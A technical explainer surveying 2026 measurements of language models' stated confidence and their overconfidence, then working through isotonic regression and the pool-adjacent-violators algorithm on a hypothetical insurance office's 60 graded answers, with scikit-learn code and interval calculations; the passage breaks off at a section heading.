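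A model whose confidence scores are saturated can still have some information about its own errors. Cacioli averaged the seven models' confidence on each question and found a correlation of 0.50 with how easy the question was. The scores therefore contain some information about difficulty, but in any single model, clustering near the maximum obscures most of it.

The stated confidence of larger models can also add little to other signals. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 18 combinations of model, question set and method. Adding stated confidence to two other signals, one reflecting the difficulty of the question and one the course of the model's written reasoning, helped in only 6 of the 18 combinations.

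### The same model on easy and hard questions

The size of the error depends heavily on the task. In April 2026, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (*BAS*, 2026) measured the uncorrected stated confidence of twelve models on SimpleQA (short factual questions), MedQA (multiple-choice medical questions) and AIME (competition mathematics problems). Expected calibration error (ECE) across the models ranged from 49.0% to 84.2% on SimpleQA and from 2.6% to 14.2% on MedQA. The table shows accuracy, then ECE, for six of the models.

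| Model | SimpleQA | MedQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 12.0% / 58.5% | 91.0% / 2.6% | 75.0% / 7.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.6% / 49.0% | 91.8% / 3.3% | 65.0% / 24.2% |
| GPT-4o | 21.4% / 70.5% | 91.3% / 3.5% | 11.7% / 73.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% / 68.1% | 84.0% / 3.6% | 8.3% / 52.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.9% / 84.2% | 79.8% / 10.6% | 11.7% / 81.4% |
| Phi-4 | 8.5% / 84.1% | 80.8% / 14.2% | 15.0% / 84.7% |

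These models can have a low ECE on MedQA even if their confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, GPT-4o's average confidence was about 92% on SimpleQA, where it got 21% right, and at most 95% on MedQA, where it got 91% right. It was well calibrated on MedQA mainly because its accuracy there happened to match its usual confidence. DeepSeek-V3.2 adjusted its confidence more, since its average on SimpleQA cannot have exceeded 67%, but that was still far above its accuracy of 18%.

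In August 2026, Shen found the same pattern across model sizes. Each of eleven models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, had a median stated confidence between 0.80 and 1.00 on every task. The smallest Qwen2.5 model answered 33.7% of grade-school science questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.497, while the largest answered 91.8% correctly and had an ECE of 0.023. Calibration improved with size because accuracy rose towards the stated confidence, which hardly changed. On the harder TruthfulQA questions, the largest Qwen2.5 model answered 78.5% correctly and had an ECE of 0.129.

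Strong models are again poorly calibrated on very hard exams. Scale AI reports a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. This measure is the square root of the average squared gap across bins, so it is never smaller than the ECE computed with the same bins. According to figures dated 18 February 2026 in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, the error was 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which answered 45.9% of the questions correctly, and 46% for Claude Opus 4.6, which answered 34.4% correctly.

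Some of that error may come from the answer key, since a confident correct answer that the key marks as wrong is counted as overconfidence. The same article describes a 2025 FutureHouse investigation that suggested around 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

### Measurements from September to November 2026

Newer models differ widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked models from six companies 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents, three times each. One version of the folder held only the relevant files, and the other added many irrelevant ones. With only the relevant files, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol rated all 123 of its answers between 90 and 100, with an average of 98.5, but got 82.9% right. Anthropic's Fable 5 rated 97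 answers in that range, with an average of 94.5, and got 94.8% of them right. It was overconfident about the 20 answers it rated 80 to 89, of which 65% were right.

Sánchez's grading program was too strict, which made the models look more overconfident than they were. It could reject "$8.4M" when the answer key had "$8.4 million". A more lenient version changed the grades of 46 of about 1,470 answers from wrong to right.

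Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, had the same difficulty with a small set of trivia questions. They reread every answer that their program had marked wrong, accepted four more from DeepSeek Flash and three more from Claude Sonnet 5, and dropped one disputed question. After that, both models were well calibrated and had AUROCs above 0.93. But each model had made fewer than ten errors, so these figures are rough.

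*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared several models in three settings. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chances of settling open conjectures in geometry before it attempted them. The ECEs below for Sánchez's study are calculated from the published accuracies in four ranges of confidence.

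| Model | Task | ECE | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 99 trivia questions | 0.029 | Meyer and colleagues, September |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99 trivia questions | 0.048 | Meyer and colleagues, September |
| Fable 5 | Financial documents: relevant files, all files | 0.045, 0.101 | Sánchez, September |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Financial documents: relevant files, all files | 0.156, 0.188 | Sánchez, September |
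| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Three settings | 0.025, 0.059, 0.075 | *Confidence Comes from Experience*, September |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Same three settings | 0.076, 0.222, 0.159 | *Confidence Comes from Experience*, September |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Same three settings | 0.087, 0.256, 0.316 | *Confidence Comes from Experience*, September |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 87 open conjectures, forecast in advance | 0.513 | Khaitan and colleagues, November |

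The last row is a special case because the model chose the problems itself, keeping only those it gave at least a 50% chance of solving. This selection favours problems whose difficulty the model underestimated. The model gave itself an average chance of 61.7% and solved 9 of the 87 problems, or 10.3%. Its forecasts still had some value for ranking, since it solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70.

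### Where the excess comes from

Part of the overconfidence arises when a model puts its confidence into words. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (May 2026) found that small models stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by their token probabilities on the same questions.

Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B tend to state their confidence in round numbers. Dai and Wang examined the models' token probabilities at the point where each writes its confidence. On a 0–100 scale, multiples of five held 92.4% and 94.1% of the probability among the most likely tokens. On a 0–20 scale, the shares were 67.3% and 69.8%. Dai and Wang suggest that the tendency comes from the frequency of round numbers in training text, but they did not measure that frequency. The tendency explains why scores cluster, but 50 is as round as 95, so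 something else must push them upwards.

**Training on human preferences.** Developers tune chat models on people's judgements of which answers are better. If people prefer answers that sound sure, this tuning would teach a model to sound sure whether or not it is right. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is mostly indirect. Wu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by He and colleagues in which such tuning could harm calibration, but that study concerned token probabilities, not stated confidence. Comparing a model's stated confidence before and after tuning is hard because the untuned model may not state any. Cacioli dropped a planned hypothesis because the untuned version of Llama 3 8B failed to give confidence ratings.

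**Rewards that ignore confidence.** Reasoning models also learn by reinforcement: they attempt problems with known answers and earn a reward for each correct one. If the reward depends only on correctness, a wrong answer stated at 99% costs no more than one stated at 40%. *Position* (2026), from August, cites two studies in which calibration got worse after reinforcement learning. An alternative reward subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence:

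$$R = y - (c - y)^2.$$

A wrong answer then earns −0.98 at 99% confidence and −0.16 at 40%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, from September 2026, reports that training Qwen3-8B with this reward lowered its ECE. The AUROC did not improve, so the model's confidence scores fell on average but separated right answers from wrong ones no better than before.

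**Confidence priors.** The same paper traces this failure to the scores that models give before reinforcement learning begins, which it calls their confidence prior. Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B each answered a set of mathematics problems ten times, and fewer than 5% of the replies had a confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model actually tries. If the model states value $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the expected reward for that value is $u_i$ and the average reward is $J$, then the training signal for $c_i$ is

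$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

Suppose the model has a 40% chance of being right but states 95% confidence in 99 out of 100 attempts and 40% in the other. The expected squared error is 0.5425 for stating 95% and 0.24 for stating 40%, so 40% is much better. Yet the training signal for stating 40% is only 0.01 × 0.2995, or about 0.003. If the model stated each value half the time, the signal would be 0.076, about 25 times as strong. A reward for correctness alone gives no signal, because $u_i$ is then the same for every stated value. A weak or absent signal explains why overconfidence persists through training, but not why it grows.

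After training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on the hard MinervaMath problems than on the easier Math500 problems, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. This is the strongest evidence for any of the four causes, since it combines a mechanism with measurements before and after training. It comes from models of modest size, and the largest commercial models may behave differently.

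### What the prompt changes

An office cannot retrain the model, but it can change the prompt. Wu and colleagues compared the usual prompt, which asks for an answer and a confidence, with one that asks for three candidate answers and a probability for each, from which they kept the candidate with the highest probability. On SimpleQA, the second prompt left accuracy largely unchanged for all five models tested but improved their answer-or-abstain scores, which heavily penalise confident errors. It also lowered expected calibration error (ECE). A likely reason is that naming alternatives leaves less probability for the top candidate.

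Asking the model to rate its answer in a separate second step also lowered ECE, and it improved the answer-or-abstain score for four of the five models, though only slightly for two. Adding this step to the three-candidate prompt made the score worse. All these comparisons used questions that the models usually got wrong, where almost anything that lowers confidence helps. On questions a model usually gets right, the same prompts could make it underconfident.

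Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash trivia questions, then asked it in a separate request for the probability that its answer was true. The model answered 90.9% of the questions correctly, but the average probability it gave was only 77.6%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.029 to 0.133.

The choice between words and numbers can matter even more. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (August 2026) put a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it had to give a number. Words are not always safer, though. Cacioli also tried a prompt with ten verbal labels, and accuracy fell below 5% in five of the seven models. The prompt told the models to rate "the answer above" without reasoning or explanation, and many may have given a label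 but no answer.

Small changes to a prompt's wording do not remove models' overall overconfidence. When Shen reworded the prompt for three models, their median confidence stayed between 0.90 and 0.95 while their accuracies ranged from 27% to 78%. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* also found overconfidence in every model after rephrasing. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a prompt's tone can raise stated confidence without making it more informative.

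The scores of individual answers are much less stable than the average score. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked about it in equivalent ways, such as by requesting the probability that it was wrong. The scores moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and between 4.0% and 9.1% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. In October, *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reported a correlation of only 0.126 between the scores from two prompt formats. The office should therefore use one fixed prompt throughout.

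## How isotonic regression fits the map

Suppose the insurance office puts 60 questions to the model with one fixed prompt and grades the answers. The model uses six confidence levels.

| Stated confidence | Right / total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 / 4 | 0.500 |
| 70 | 2 / 6 | 0.333 |
| 80 | 5 / 10 | 0.500 |
| 90 | 13 / 20 | 0.650 |
| 95 | 7 / 12 | 0.583 |
| 100 | 7 / 8 | 0.875 |

The average stated confidence is 0.86, but only 36 of the 60 answers are right, an accuracy of 0.60. Isotonic regression fits probabilities as close as possible to the accuracies at the six confidence levels, with the constraint that the probability never falls as stated confidence rises. If the office instead used the accuracies themselves, as Tian and colleagues did with verbal labels, an answer at 70 would get a lower probability than one at 50, and an answer at 95 a lower one than an answer at 90, because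 of only a few graded answers.

### The least-squares problem

Given the graded pairs $(c_i, y_i)$, isotonic regression chooses, among all non-decreasing functions $g$, one that minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(g(c_i)-y_i\bigr)^2.$$

This sum is $N$ times the Brier score on the labelled set. The method requires only that $g(c) \le g(c')$ whenever $c < c'$, and does not assume a particular shape such as a straight line or an S-curve. Without this requirement, $g$ could reproduce each 0 and 1 exactly if every answer had a distinct score. In *Isotone Optimization in R*, de Leeuw, Hornik and Mair (2009) point out that the order restriction prevents such a perfect but useless fit.

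Stated confidence has many ties, which makes the problem much smaller. Let level $k$ have $n_k$ answers with accuracy $a_k$, and let $g_k$ be the probability that the map gives to that level. The squared errors at the level add up to

$$\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{level } k}(g_k-y_i)^2 = n_k\,(g_k-a_k)^2 + n_k\,a_k(1-a_k).$$

The last term depends only on the labels, so no choice of $g_k$ can change it. What remains is to minimize

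$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k\,(g_k-a_k)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad g_1 \le g_2 \le \dots \le g_K.$$

The office's 60 answers reduce to six accuracies, each weighted by its number of answers. The fixed terms sum to 13.175, or 0.2196 per answer. No function of these six levels can have a Brier score below 0.2196 on these 60 answers, even if it ignores their order.

### Pooling adjacent violators

The neighbouring levels 50 and 70 have accuracies that are out of order, 0.500 and 0.333. If a non-decreasing map gave 50 a lower probability than 70, then either its value at 50 would be below 0.500 or its value at 70 would be above 0.333, since otherwise 50 would have the higher value. Moving that value slightly towards its level's accuracy would reduce the squared error, and it would not break the order because the two values would only get closer together. The best map therefore gives both levels the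 same probability, and they can then be treated as a single level with ten answers, four of them right.

The pool adjacent violators algorithm (PAV) repeats this step until nothing is out of order:

```
blocks = empty list
for each confidence level, from lowest to highest:
    add a new block holding this level, its right answers and its total
    while there are two or more blocks, and the last block's accuracy
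          is no higher than that of the block before it:
        merge the last two blocks, adding up their counts
give every level the accuracy of its block
```

On the office's data, PAV starts with level 50, which has an accuracy of 0.500. Level 70 has a lower accuracy, 0.333, so PAV merges the two into a block with 4 right answers out of 10, or 0.400. Level 80 is higher, at 0.500, and starts a new block, as does level 90, at 0.650. Level 95 is lower than level 90, at 0.583, so PAV merges those two into a block with 20 right answers out of 32, or 0.625. Level 100 stays separate at 0.875.

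| Stated confidence | Accuracy | Block | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.500 | 4 / 10 | 0.400 |
| 70 | 0.333 | 4 / 10 | 0.400 |
| 80 | 0.500 | 5 / 10 | 0.500 |
| 90 | 0.650 | 20 / 32 | 0.625 |
| 95 | 0.583 | 20 / 32 | 0.625 |
| 100 | 0.875 | 7 / 8 | 0.875 |

The inner loop is necessary because a merger can give the new block a lower accuracy than the block before it. If only 2 of the 12 answers at 95 had been right, the block of 90 and 95 would have had an accuracy of 15/32, or 0.469. That is below the 0.500 at level 80, so PAV would have merged all three levels into one block with an accuracy of 20/42, or 0.476.

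With $K$ levels there can be at most $K-1$ mergers, so anyone can do the calculation on paper. Brümmer and du Preez (2013), in *The PAV Algorithm Optimizes Binary Proper Scoring Rules*, prove that the algorithm reaches the same unique solution whichever out-of-order neighbouring pair it pools at each step.

A closed formula gives the same values without any merging. Write $A(i,j)$ for the joint accuracy of levels $i$ to $j$, that is, all their right answers divided by all their answers. Then

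$$g_k = \max_{i \le k}\;\min_{j \ge k}\; A(i,j).$$

To find the value for 90, we list every run of levels that contains it. In the table below, each row gives the level where a run starts, and each column gives the level where it ends.

| Run starts at | Ends at 90 | Ends at 95 | Ends at 100 | Lowest in row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.550 | 0.558 | 0.600 | 0.550 |
| 70 | 0.556 | 0.563 | 0.607 | 0.556 |
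| 80 | 0.600 | 0.595 | 0.640 | 0.595 |
| 90 | 0.650 | 0.625 | 0.675 | 0.625 |

The highest of the row minima is 0.625, which matches the PAV result. The formula is slower than PAV but useful for checking a single level by hand.

### What the fit optimizes

On these 60 answers, the Brier score falls from 0.298 for the raw stated confidence to 0.221 for the fitted probabilities. The base-rate predictor, which gives every answer a probability of 0.60, scores 0.240. The order restriction raises the fitted score by only 0.002 above the lowest that any function of the six levels could reach.

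Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, use these three scores to split the raw Brier score into parts:

$$\underbrace{0.298}_{\text{raw score}} = \underbrace{0.077}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{0.019}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{0.240}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Miscalibration is the raw score minus the fitted score, and it measures how much the wrong stated confidences worsen the score. Discrimination is the base-rate score minus the fitted score, and it measures how much the confidence levels help tell right answers from wrong ones. In the office's case, most of the improvement comes from removing overconfidence, and the levels contribute only a little. Both differences are somewhat too large because the office fitted and scored the map on the same answers.

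Each block's fitted probability is the block's accuracy on the labelled set, so the calibration error on that set is zero and the average fitted probability equals the overall accuracy of 0.60. The blocks also act as bins, so nobody has to choose bins by hand. Dimitriadis and colleagues say that no other choice of bins gives better corrected scores, provided that the probabilities may not fall as stated confidence rises. If the office had chosen two bins by hand, 50 to 80 and 90 to 100, their accuracies would have been 0.450 and 0.675, and the Brier score would have been 0.229, worse than the 0.221 from the blocks.

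Someone who preferred log loss to squared error would get the same map. The number of right answers at each level follows a binomial distribution if the answers are independent, and the likelihood of the office's grades is then proportional to

$$\prod_{k=1}^{K} g_k^{\,n_k a_k}\,(1-g_k)^{\,n_k(1-a_k)}.$$

PAV also maximizes this likelihood, and so minimizes log loss, among non-decreasing maps. The fitted probabilities have a log loss of 0.631, compared with 0.673 for the base-rate predictor. The raw stated confidence has an infinite log loss because one of the eight answers at 100% is wrong.

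The two measures agree because the argument for merging uses only one property of squared error: a group's total error shrinks as its shared probability moves towards the group's accuracy. Brümmer and du Preez show that every regular binary proper scoring rule has this property, where "regular" means, roughly, that a penalty can be infinite only when the forecaster gave the actual outcome a probability of zero. One such rule gives a fixed penalty for each right answer below a threshold and another for each wrong answer above it, and the threshold sets the ratio of the two. At a threshold of 0.6, the penalty for a wrong answer is 1.5 times the penalty for a right one. This is close to the office's problem of paying clerks to check answers. If the office chooses the threshold that matches the ratio of its two costs, no non-decreasing map would give it a lower bill on the labelled set than the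 one isotonic regression fits.

As with verbal labels, the fit depends only on the order of the stated numbers. Changing 100% to 99% before fitting therefore has no effect unless the model also states 99%.

### From bioassay to classifier scores

Ayer, Brunk and colleagues (1955) described PAV in *An Empirical Distribution Function for Sampling with Incomplete Information*. They considered a series of events whose probabilities have a known order, and showed that pooling the out-of-order success rates gives the maximum-likelihood estimates. They wrote that this grouping "might very well appeal to an investigator on purely intuitive grounds". They stated the method for probabilities that never rise, so calibrating stated confidence requires reversing the order. Their examples came from bioassay, which measures how the response to a substance changes with the dose, and from the testing of proximity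 fuzes.

Others reached similar results at about the same time. De Leeuw and colleagues recount that Constance van Eeden defended a dissertation on the problem in Amsterdam in 1958. They report that van Eeden's supervisor said in his speech that an American professor had published on it just before the work was finished. Papers by Miles and by Bartholomew followed in 1959.

Zadrozny and Elkan (2002), in *Transforming classifier scores into accurate multiclass probability estimates*, brought isotonic regression to machine learning. They wanted to get probabilities from any classifier that can rank examples, even if its scores are not meaningful as probabilities. They tested the method on naive Bayes and support vector machine classifiers, with tasks that included direct marketing, text categorization and digit recognition. It suits stated confidence well, because stated confidence often ranks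 answers better than it estimates their probability of being correct. In 2020, Dimitriadis and colleagues proposed using PAV to draw reliability diagrams, a use that *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes as recent.

*Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) applied isotonic regression to the stated confidence of seven models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The Brier score fell from 0.326 to 0.231 on 1,953 responses to held-out questions.

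### Fitting it in Python

The Python library scikit-learn includes isotonic regression. The office can pass in the six accuracies with their counts as weights:

```python
import numpy as np
from sklearn.isotonic import IsotonicRegression

level = np.array([50, 70, 80, 90, 95, 100])
right = np.array([2, 2, 5, 13, 7, 7])
total = np.array([4, 6, 10, 20, 12, 8])

iso = IsotonicRegression(out_of_bounds="clip")
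iso.fit(level, right / total, sample_weight=total)

iso.predict(level)      # 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.625, 0.625, 0.875
iso.predict([85, 30])   # 0.5625, 0.4
```

Passing in the 60 separate pairs of stated confidence and correctness label gives the same map, because scikit-learn gives equal fitted values to answers with equal stated confidence. De Leeuw and colleagues call this the secondary treatment of ties. Under the primary treatment, tied answers may get different values, as long as the values follow the order of the labels. R users may get the primary treatment without choosing it, because CVXR's *Isotonic Regression*, a tutorial for an R optimization package, lists it as the default in the R package isotone.

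For the office's 60 pairs, the primary treatment would map a stated confidence of 90% to 0.417 for wrong answers and 0.722 for right ones. The Brier score would drop to 0.170, even though no function of the six levels can score below 0.2196. This fit can't be used on new answers, because choosing between 0.417 and 0.722 requires already knowing whether the answer is right. An R user can avoid the problem by setting the option to "secondary" or by adding up the counts for each level before fitting.

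The default value of `increasing`, `True`, is the right choice because it fits a rising map. According to scikit-learn's *IsotonicRegression* page, "auto" chooses a rising or falling map from the sign of a rank correlation in the data. If a model's stated confidence carries hardly any information, that sign is nearly random, and the office could get a map that assigns a lower probability to answers stated at 100% confidence than to those stated at 50%.

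### Levels missing from the labelled set

The fit determines the map only at the six confidence levels in the labelled set. When the model later states 85%, which falls between two of those levels, any value from the lower level's fitted value to the upper level's keeps the map non-decreasing and leaves the squared error unchanged. The office therefore has to choose a rule. A step rule uses the fitted value of the nearest lower level, while linear interpolation draws a straight line between the two neighbouring points.

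| New stated confidence | Range the fit allows | Step rule | Interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.400 only | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 75 | 0.400–0.500 | 0.400 | 0.450 |
| 85 | 0.500–0.625 | 0.500 | 0.5625 |
| 99 | 0.625–0.875 | 0.625 | 0.825 |

Interpolation is the common choice. scikit-learn's `predict` uses it, and Dimitriadis and colleagues and Brümmer and du Preez recommend or use it. But it relies on the distances between the stated numbers, which the fit ignores, and there is little reason to think that 99 lies four fifths of the way from 95 to 100 in any sense that matters for accuracy. It can't be used with verbal labels, since no phrase lies a known fraction of the way from "likely" to "almost certain". The step rule needs only the order of the stated confidences, so it works for verbal labels too. It is also safer for the office, where letting a wrong answer through is probably worse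 than checking a right one.

Neither rule covers a level below the lowest in the labelled set. If the model states 30%, the fit allows anything from 0 to 0.400. With `out_of_bounds="clip"`, scikit-learn returns the value at the nearest end, here 0.400, the highest the fit allows. This is harmless if the office checks everything below, say, 0.6 anyway.

Without that setting, scikit-learn returns "not a number" for such answers. In Python, every greater-than or less-than comparison with "not a number" is false, so a script that sends an answer to a clerk only if its probability is less than 0.6 would not send the 30% answer.

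If all eight answers at 100% had been correct, the fitted probability would have been exactly 1, and a single later mistake at that level would have made the log loss infinite. The office can prevent this by setting `y_min=0.01` and `y_max=0.99` in scikit-learn, which keeps the fitted values within those limits, but 0.99 is still far too confident for a level with only eight answers.

### Testing the monotonicity assumption

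Everything so far assumes that the chance of being right never falls as stated confidence rises. Dimitriadis and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that practitioners already dismiss falling estimates as artefacts and that the restriction makes the fit more stable where data are sparse. Both arguments are reasonable for a small labelled set, but neither shows that the assumption is true of a particular model.

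The assumption that accuracy never falls as stated confidence rises could fail at the office's two lowest levels. Perhaps the model gives 50% mostly on yes-or-no questions it can't decide, where a guess is right half the time, and 70% on questions that ask for an amount, where a guess is nearly always wrong. If the true accuracies are 0.500 at level 50 and 0.333 at level 70, PAV would still merge the two levels, and more data would not help, because the fit would approach their weighted average of 0.400. Answers at 50 would get a probability 10 points too low, and answers at 70 would get one almost 7 points too high.

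The damage to the Brier score is small. If two merged levels make up shares $w_1$ and $w_2$ of all answers and their true accuracies differ by $d$, the merger costs

$$\frac{w_1 w_2}{w_1+w_2}\,d^2,$$

which is 0.001 here. The merged block even remains calibrated, since 40% of all answers given 0.400 are right. That holds only while the two levels keep occurring in the same proportions, however. If the office later asks mostly questions about amounts, nearly all of these answers will come from level 70, and the true figure for the block will drop towards 0.333.

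*Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) notes that violations of the monotonicity assumption appear as horizontal segments in the fitted curve, and treats these segments as a sign of poor calibration. But noise produces the same flat segments, so the office has to check how many labelled examples each one contains.

For two levels, a short calculation is enough. Levels 50 and 70 have ten answers between them, of which four are right. If the levels were equally accurate, the four right answers would be spread over the ten at random. The chance that two or more of them land among the four answers at level 50 is

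$$\frac{\binom{4}{2}\binom{6}{2}+\binom{4}{3}\binom{6}{1}+\binom{4}{4}\binom{6}{0}}{\binom{10}{4}} = \frac{90+24+1}{210} \approx 0.55.$$

A reversal at least this large would therefore appear more than half the time even if the two levels were equally accurate. The same calculation for 90 and 95 gives 0.50. Neither reversal is evidence against the assumption, so merging the levels is sensible in both cases.

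With ten times as many answers and the same accuracies, 20 out of 40 against 20 out of 60, the gap would be about 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. At the office's current mix, that would take 600 graded answers. The office could grade fewer by taking extra answers from only the two suspicious levels. It should use these for the comparison but leave them out of the fit, because they would change the proportions in the merged block. Using fresh answers also avoids the bias of picking the largest reversal in the data and then testing it on the same data.

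The office can test all levels at once by simulating new labels from the fitted probabilities, as Dimitriadis and colleagues do to draw confidence bands around the curve. For each simulated set, the office would run PAV again and record how much squared error the order restriction adds. The restriction adds 0.1 in total in the real data. If that figure were larger than 95% of the simulated ones, some reversal would probably be genuine.

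The problem is more serious when accuracy does not rise with stated confidence at all. In 5 of the 22 combinations of model and task that Shen tested, the AUROC was below 0.5, so wrong answers tended to have slightly higher stated confidence than right ones. The lowest value was 0.468, on 617 questions, which could occur by chance if stated confidence were unrelated to correctness. In Shen's worst cases, isotonic regression merged all the levels into one, so every answer received the base rate as its confidence. That result is reasonable unless the reversal is real and strong enough to exploit.

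If a reversal persists in fresh data, it is best to find the cause. In the example above, the office could fit one map for yes-or-no questions and another for amounts, and stated confidence might well rise with accuracy within each group. Another option is to relax the restriction. *Binary classifier calibration using an ensemble of piecewise linear regression models* (2022) calls monotonicity the key limitation of isotonic calibration and combines several "near-isotonic" fits, which penalize a fall in probability instead of forbidding it. This makes sense with thousands of labels, but with 60 the extra freedom would mostly let the map reproduce accidents such as the two reversals above, so the office should keep the strict order.

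## How much a small labelled set can determine

The map fitted to the office's 60 answers assigns a probability of 0.875 to any answer the model states with 100% confidence. That figure comes from eight graded answers, seven of which were right. Eight answers are too few to determine a percentage to three digits, or even to show whether the clerk can rely on answers stated at 100%.

### Intervals for the fitted values

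A 95% interval for a proportion contains the true accuracies under which the observed count would not be surprising. If the model's true accuracy when it states 100% confidence were below 0.47, it would get seven or more of eight answers right less than 2.5% of the time. If that accuracy were above 0.997, the model would get seven or fewer right less than 2.5% of the time. The interval for seven right answers out of eight therefore runs from 0.47 to 0.997.

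If all eight answers had been right, the map would have given 1.0. But a model with a true accuracy of 0.688 would still get eight answers in a row right 5% of the time, since $0.688^8 \approx 0.05$. The one-sided 95% upper limit on the error rate would therefore be 31%, even with a perfect record. To lower that limit to 5%, the office would need 59 right answers in a row at that one level.

The same calculation for each block gives the following.

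| Stated confidence | Right / total | Fitted probability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 70 | 4 / 10 | 0.400 | 0.12–0.74 |
| 80 | 5 / 10 | 0.500 | 0.19–0.81 |
| 90 and 95 | 20 / 32 | 0.625 | 0.44–0.79 |
| 100 | 7 / 8 | 0.875 | 0.47–0.997 |
| All answers | 36 / 60 | 0.600 | 0.47–0.72 |

The last row is the most useful. The average stated confidence was 0.86, well above 0.72, so the office can be sure that the model is overconfident. It can be much less sure that higher stated confidence means higher accuracy, because 0.6 lies inside all four of the other intervals. A trend test is more sensitive because it uses all the levels at once. If accuracy were the same at every level, a rise this strong would still appear about one time in 19.

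The intervals for the merged blocks are somewhat too narrow, because PAV used the same answers to choose which levels to merge. But they also don't use the assumption that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. Under that assumption, the accuracy at 100 is at least the average accuracy over 90, 95 and 100. The model got 27 of 40 right at those three levels, with an interval from 0.51 to 0.81, so this strong assumption raises the lower limit for 100 only slightly, from 0.47 to 0.51.

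### What merging gains, and why the ends are weakest

The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ answers is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. It is 0.107 for level 90 alone, 0.142 for level 95 alone, and 0.086 for the merged block of 32 answers. If the two levels differ in true accuracy, the merged estimate is biased for both, but with these counts merging still gives a smaller expected squared error than keeping them apart unless the true accuracies differ by more than about 18 points.

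A stronger statement holds for the whole map. Guntuboyina and Sen (2017), in *Nonparametric Shape-restricted Regression*, describe the isotonic fit as a projection, meaning the nearest point to the data within the set of all non-decreasing sequences. That set is convex, and projecting onto a convex set never moves a point further from anything inside it. If the true accuracies $\theta_k$ are non-decreasing, then

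$$\sum_k n_k(g_k-\theta_k)^2 \;\le\; \sum_k n_k(a_k-\theta_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k n_k(a_k-g_k)^2,$$

where $a_k$ is the measured accuracy at level $k$ and $g_k$ the fitted value. This is true of every sample, not just on average. The last sum is 0.1 in the office's data, so the map is closer to the truth than the six raw accuracies by at least that much, whatever the truth is, provided the order assumption holds.

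The gain is largest when accuracy does not depend on stated confidence. For normally distributed noise and a flat truth, Guntuboyina and Sen give the total squared error of the fit as $\sigma^2(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots)$, with one term per data point. Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one correctness label. For six equally common levels, the total is 2.45$\sigma^2$, compared with 6$\sigma^2$ for the raw accuracies and $\sigma^2$ for the base-rate predictor. With 60 labels and an accuracy of 0.6, the typical error per answer is about 0.10 for isotonic regression, 0.15 for the raw accuracies and 0.06 for the base rate. Isotonic regression removes much of the noise, but its fit still contains some steps that are absent from the true accuracies.

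Those invented steps do the most damage at the two ends. By the max-min formula, the fitted value at the highest level is

$$g_K = \max_{i \le K} A(i,K),$$

which is never below that level's own accuracy. Merging can only raise the top value, and by the same argument it can only lower the bottom one. A level in the middle can move either way, so its errors partly cancel. Suppose a model has two levels with ten graded answers each and a true accuracy of 0.6 at both. The fitted values average about 0.56 and 0.64, an 8-point difference produced entirely by noise.

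Scores with many distinct values make the problem worse, because a single answer can then form a block. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, fitted separate maps to groups of questions for a small classifier that reports a probability for each option. In one group of 25 yes-or-no items, 24 of which the classifier got right, the isotonic map returned only 0 or 1. *Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* (2015) shows that isotonic maps are almost certain to reach an infinite log loss on a large enough test set. Capping the fitted values prevents this, but the end of the map still depends on just as few labelled answers.

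### How fast the error shrinks

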